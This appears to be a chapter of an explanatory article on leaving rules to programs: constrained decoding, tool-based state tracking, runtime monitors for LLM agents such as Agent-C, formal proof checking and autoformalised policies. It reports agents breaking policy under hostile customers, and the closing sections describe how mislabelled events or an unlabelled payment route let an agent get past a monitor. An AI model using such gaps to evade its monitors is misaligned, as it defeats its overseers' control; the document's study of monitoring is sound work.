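A program should check the results wherever the rule allows it. When Harada and colleagues had a language model judge answers to prompts with ten instructions, it passed 66% of them as fully correct, while a program passed 21%. For a policy that must hold throughout a file, one wrong entry should fail the whole file, and each file needs several runs.

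## Leaving the rule to a program

A program that can check a finished case file can often enforce the rule while the model is still working. The program then keeps the exact memory outside the network, so the network doesn't need a built-in stack or training to keep a reliable state.

### Masking forbidden tokens

A language model picks each token according to a list of probabilities. *Constrained decoding* sets the probability of every token that would break a given grammar to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023), Brandon Willard and Rémi Louf do this with a finite automaton. Before the model starts, a program lists which tokens the automaton can read from each state. While the model writes, the program only has to look up the current state. In a field for decimal numbers, the token ".42" is legal after "1"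 but not after "1.5".

Checking nested brackets also requires a stack, so the program runs a parser. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small grammar for sums such as 1+2 and (1+2)+3. A token is legal if the sum can still be completed after it.

| Next token | After "1" | After "(1" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Legal | Legal |
| + | Legal | Legal |
| ( | Masked | Masked |
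| ) | Masked | Legal |
| )+ | Masked | Legal |
| End of text | Legal | Masked |

Suppose that after "1" the model gives 40% to the closing bracket, 30% to the plus sign, 20% to ending the text and 10% to "2". The mask removes the bracket and divides the other probabilities by 0.6, which raises them to 50%, 33% and 17%.

Tokens make this harder than ordinary parsing, because one token can contain several symbols of the grammar or only part of one. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and parsing each one separately would take seconds per step instead of milliseconds. Engines therefore take shortcuts, and earlier research found that some let illegal text through while others blocked legal tokens.

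Bhat and colleagues verified one algorithm, GreatGramma, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They proved that its mask allows exactly the tokens from which a legal text can still follow. In doing so, they found that a bug in the published version could let a model stop partway through a symbol. The proof assumes that whitespace can separate any two symbols without changing the meaning. That may not hold for languages such as Python, where indentation matters.

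### Whether masking makes answers worse

A mask guarantees the form of an answer, and researchers disagree about what it does to the content. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give an argument that it should do no harm. Let P be the probability that the model writes the correct answer without a mask, and let Zₜ be the total probability of the legal tokens at step t on the way to that answer. Masking changes P to

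P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Each Zₜ is at most 1, so the result is never smaller than P. The argument holds only if the prompt and preceding reasoning are the same and the format permits the correct answer. In tests with open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that masking matched or improved accuracy under these conditions. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4 percentage points, came from constraints that also ruled out impossible answers, such as strings of the wrong length.

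But the argument treats the correct answer as one exact string, and a model may be more likely to write it another way. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives the example of a number field that forbids commas. A model that would otherwise write 89,000 can't write the comma after 89, and may produce 890000 instead.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured a much larger loss of accuracy in a model with 1.5 billion parameters that turned requests into calendar entries. When only the prompt asked for the format, all 200 entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. With a mask, all were still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 had only the duration wrong. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute booking, which a calendar would accept. The effect varied between models, and masking improved another small model's accuracy on a different set of tasks.

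Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that just asking for a format lowered the accuracy of six open models by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for masking. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy from the request. Letting a model reason freely before formatting its answer recovered most of the lost accuracy, and Ray recommends the same order. An office policy would therefore leave the reasoning unconstrained and mask only the final decision or tool call.

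### Letting code keep the state

A model can also write a program that does the tracking. For the duty roster, two lines of Python are enough:

```
for first, second in swaps:
    duty[first], duty[second] = duty[second], duty[first]
```

These lines work for a log of five swaps or five million, provided the program reads the log directly. If the model instead copies the swaps into the program, each entry is another chance to make a mistake.

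In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how much a tool could help twelve models put up to 16 objects into a target order by swapping neighbours. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% with written reasoning alone and 76% to 94% when they could call an exact solver. The remaining failures came from formatting, parsing and copying errors between the model and the solver. Because the solver was always correct, Guo and colleagues treat the gap as an upper bound on what delegation can gain.

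Wu is affiliated with two AI companies, Brain Investing and Stellaris AI, that may have commercial interests in systems that use tools. Guo and colleagues disclose this and state that the companies did not fund the study or have any role in it.

The researchers also argue that the architecture limits how well a model can track state by written reasoning. They model the chance of a mistake at step i as ε₀ + γi/L, where ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ is the rate at which attention decays, and L is the number of steps over which attention stays usable. Fitted to GPT-4o, this formula gives an error rate that starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of a run without mistakes is then about 77% after 10 steps, 50% after 22 and 34% after 30. These figures are close to the measured ones, but the researchers chose the formula's parameters to fit those measurements.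 Accuracy fell to 50% at between 19 and 31 steps for the main models they studied.

Guo and colleagues suggest that attention spreads out as the text grows, so the model reads its own record of the state less clearly. They assume that each attention head puts 95% of its weight on a number of positions that grows only with the square root of the context length, and that the value vectors are nearly uncorrelated. Their capacity theorem needs only the second assumption. For rough estimates of GPT-4o's size, the theorem allows about 2^18,425 distinguishable states, or 18,425 bits, while the order of 16 objects takes about 44 bits. They point out that total capacity therefore can't be what limits the models. They suppose instead that less information gets through at each step, and they call a rigorous link between the two an open problem. They calculate that the measured spread of attention accounts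 for only about 11% of the growth in errors, and they did not measure the rest.

The most direct test by Guo and colleagues was to train Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions, which raised its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. This is weak evidence for a ceiling because it covers one small model, and they accept that larger models and datasets are needed to separate limited capacity from limited data. The model that got furthest, o3-mini, is also smaller than o3, and they attribute its lead to how it reasons. The theory of scratchpads also counts against a ceiling, since some transformer can track the order through any number of written steps.

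The practical result is firmer. For the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, the solver did better at every depth.

### Stopping a forbidden action

When a model works as an agent, damage usually comes from its actions rather than its text. *Runtime checking* puts a monitor between the agent and its tools. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, described such monitors as automata that run alongside a program. The automaton checks each step before the program takes it. If the automaton has a transition for that step, the step goes ahead and the automaton changes state. Otherwise, the monitor stops it.

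For the refund rule, the monitor needs only the states U (identity unverified) and V (verified). The broken state X disappears, because the monitor refuses the action that would lead there:

```
proposed action        o       r        v       r
monitor              allows  blocks   allows  allows
state            U     U       U        V       V
```

The agent tries to pay a refund too early, and the monitor blocks the call. The agent then verifies the customer and pays. Schneider's monitors halt the whole program when it violates a rule, but Schneider also considers reporting the refusal so that the program can choose another step, as the agent does here.

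Monitors are easy to combine because an action goes ahead only if every monitor allows it. Eighty rules can each have a small automaton, which checks its rule as exactly as it would alone. By contrast, the language models in Eliav's essay experiment almost never satisfied eighty rules at once.

### Rules that a monitor cannot enforce

Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules whose violations each happen by some definite point and cannot be repaired afterward. Paying an unverified customer is one such violation.

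"Every complaint is eventually answered" is not a safety property. However long a complaint has waited, an answer might still come, so the monitor never has an action to block. Schneider's example is a guarantee that customers receive the service they paid for. After the seller takes payment, a monitor can block every action except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

A deadline can make such a rule enforceable. If an agent may take at most 20 other actions before it answers a complaint, the monitor can block the twenty-first. A rule with a 48-hour deadline is also a safety property, but Schneider points out that a monitor can't enforce real-time limits, because it can't stop time from passing.

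Other rules depend on what would have happened in different circumstances. For example, if a customer's nationality must not affect refunds, a single case file can't show a violation, because we would also need to know how the company would have treated a customer of another nationality. Schneider excludes rules about the flow of information for the same reason.

Whether a monitor can enforce a rule is thus a separate question from how much memory the rule needs. If only one complaint can be open at a time, the complaint rule takes two states, but a monitor still can't enforce it. Nested authorisations need a stack, and a monitor can block any that would close out of order, but it can't ensure that they all eventually close. An automaton that reads the finished file will find an open authorisation or unanswered complaint, but too late to prevent it. Monitors that can also act, for example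 by sending a reply, can enforce some of these rules.

### A monitor for customer-service agents

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a monitor that enforces rules about the sequence of an agent's actions. For example, an agent may look up an order only after identifying the customer who placed it. Agent-C turns the rules and the log so far into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the proposed call would break a rule. If it would, the model has to generate another call.

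The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, and on 34 hostile scenarios in which a customer tries to get something the policy forbids. The table shows the percentage of runs without a violation.

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | GPT-5 alone | Either model with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 93.0 | 91.9 | 100 |
| Airline | 70.0 | 71.3 | 100 |
| Retail, hostile customers | 23.5 | 70.6 | 100 |
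| Airline, hostile customers | 47.1 | 78.4 | 100 |

The results in the last column follow from the design, because they count only violations of rules that Agent-C enforces. The agents also completed more tasks, which is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% of retail tasks without a violation, up from 76.5%, and 43.5% of airline tasks, up from 42.0%. More than half of the airline tasks still failed, so following every rule does not ensure that an agent completes its task.

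With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C raised the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds, a 44% increase. Checking a rule can take far less time than that. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a check that only looked up a value in a table took about 1.4 microseconds. Agent-C, by contrast, runs a general-purpose solver and makes the model rewrite rejected calls.

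### Seventeen million checked lines

Mathematical proof is the most extreme case of leaving rules to a program. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Alpöge had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines, and every step has to follow from earlier ones by Lean's fixed rules of inference.

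Without a checker, a writer would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of getting that many right. A checker removes the need for such reliability, because it rejects faulty steps and the writer can try again. A longer text then mostly just takes more computing time.

The checker could have faults, so mathematicians checked the proof with several. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step, and that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof, in less than 28 minutes according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

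None of these programs can check whether the formal theorem means what mathematicians intend. If Lean's version of the Riemann hypothesis differed from the real one, a flawless proof would establish the wrong result. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, therefore lists a correct formal statement as its first criterion. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement, so people did not have to read the 17 million lines.

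### Turning a policy into a formal rule

An office policy seldom comes with a formal statement that experts have vetted, so somebody has to write one. The monitor cannot correct mistakes in that statement. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states that if a policy omits a required condition, "runtime enforcement cannot recover the missing intent."

Language models can translate written rules into code. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) of the company Sondera started from an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues had one model write the rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. A program checked the result for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether it matched the original wording, with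 no guarantee that this judgement was correct.

Mondl and colleagues then applied the policy to recorded runs of an agent. In one set of 300 runs on ordinary tasks, 86 included an attempt to change a record, and the policy blocked 85 of them. They present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy. The benchmark behind the tasks has no safety policy, so many of these runs may really have broken the rules. But a policy that blocks nearly every change could also be far too strict, and the study did not measure how much useful work the agent could still do. They also warn that developers tend to switch off protections that get in the way.

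Cedar also keeps no memory between requests, so it can't express the refund rule unless another program stores whether the customer has been verified. Mondl and colleagues leave rules about the order of events to future work.

Kamath and colleagues had a better result with Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and an agent scored the same with these rules as with the handwritten ones. Still, *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that models can produce plausible but incorrect rules, and that ambiguous wording can lead to incomplete ones. Some instructions are hard to formalise, such as "respond as soon as possible", an example from *interwhen* (2026).

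One way to find mistakes is to try to prove that the formal policy has a simpler property that everyone can understand. *Tether* (2026) does this in Lean, for example by proving that secret data never reach an agent, no matter what actions it takes or how many. A failed proof can expose a missing condition, but only if somebody thought to test that property.

### Labelling events

An automaton reads symbols, so something has to turn events into symbols first. Suppose a caller guesses at a customer's postcode and gets it wrong, but the model takes this for a successful check and labels it v:

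```
event              greeting   wrong postcode   refund
correct label          o            o             r
state            U     U            U          blocked

model's label          o            v             r
state            U     U            V           V, paid
```

The automaton works perfectly both times. In the second case, it applies the rule exactly to a file that doesn't describe what happened.

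How long a labelling error affects the result depends on the kind of rule. One false v makes the automaton allow every later refund in the file. A misread approval setting causes errors until the next setting is read correctly, while a missed refund makes the audit count wrong for the rest of the file. A longer file gives the model more chances to mislabel something, though it is no harder for the automaton to process.

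Some labels require no judgement by the model. The monitor can recognise a refund because the agent has to call the payment tool. Agent-C's identity rule similarly compares the result of a customer lookup with the owner of the order. For consent, however, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the agent calls to record that the customer agreed. If the agent mistakes "I'll think about it" for a yes, the log will show consent and the monitor will allow the next action. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes a system called TemporalGuard that checks whole conversations, and it too must first turn each message into statements that are true or false.

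The labels also have to cover every way of producing the same result. Schneider notes that a ban on sending messages works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending one, including those deep in the system. If an agent can also pay customers through goodwill credits, and the monitor labels those credits o, the agent can pay an unverified customer without breaking the formal rule.
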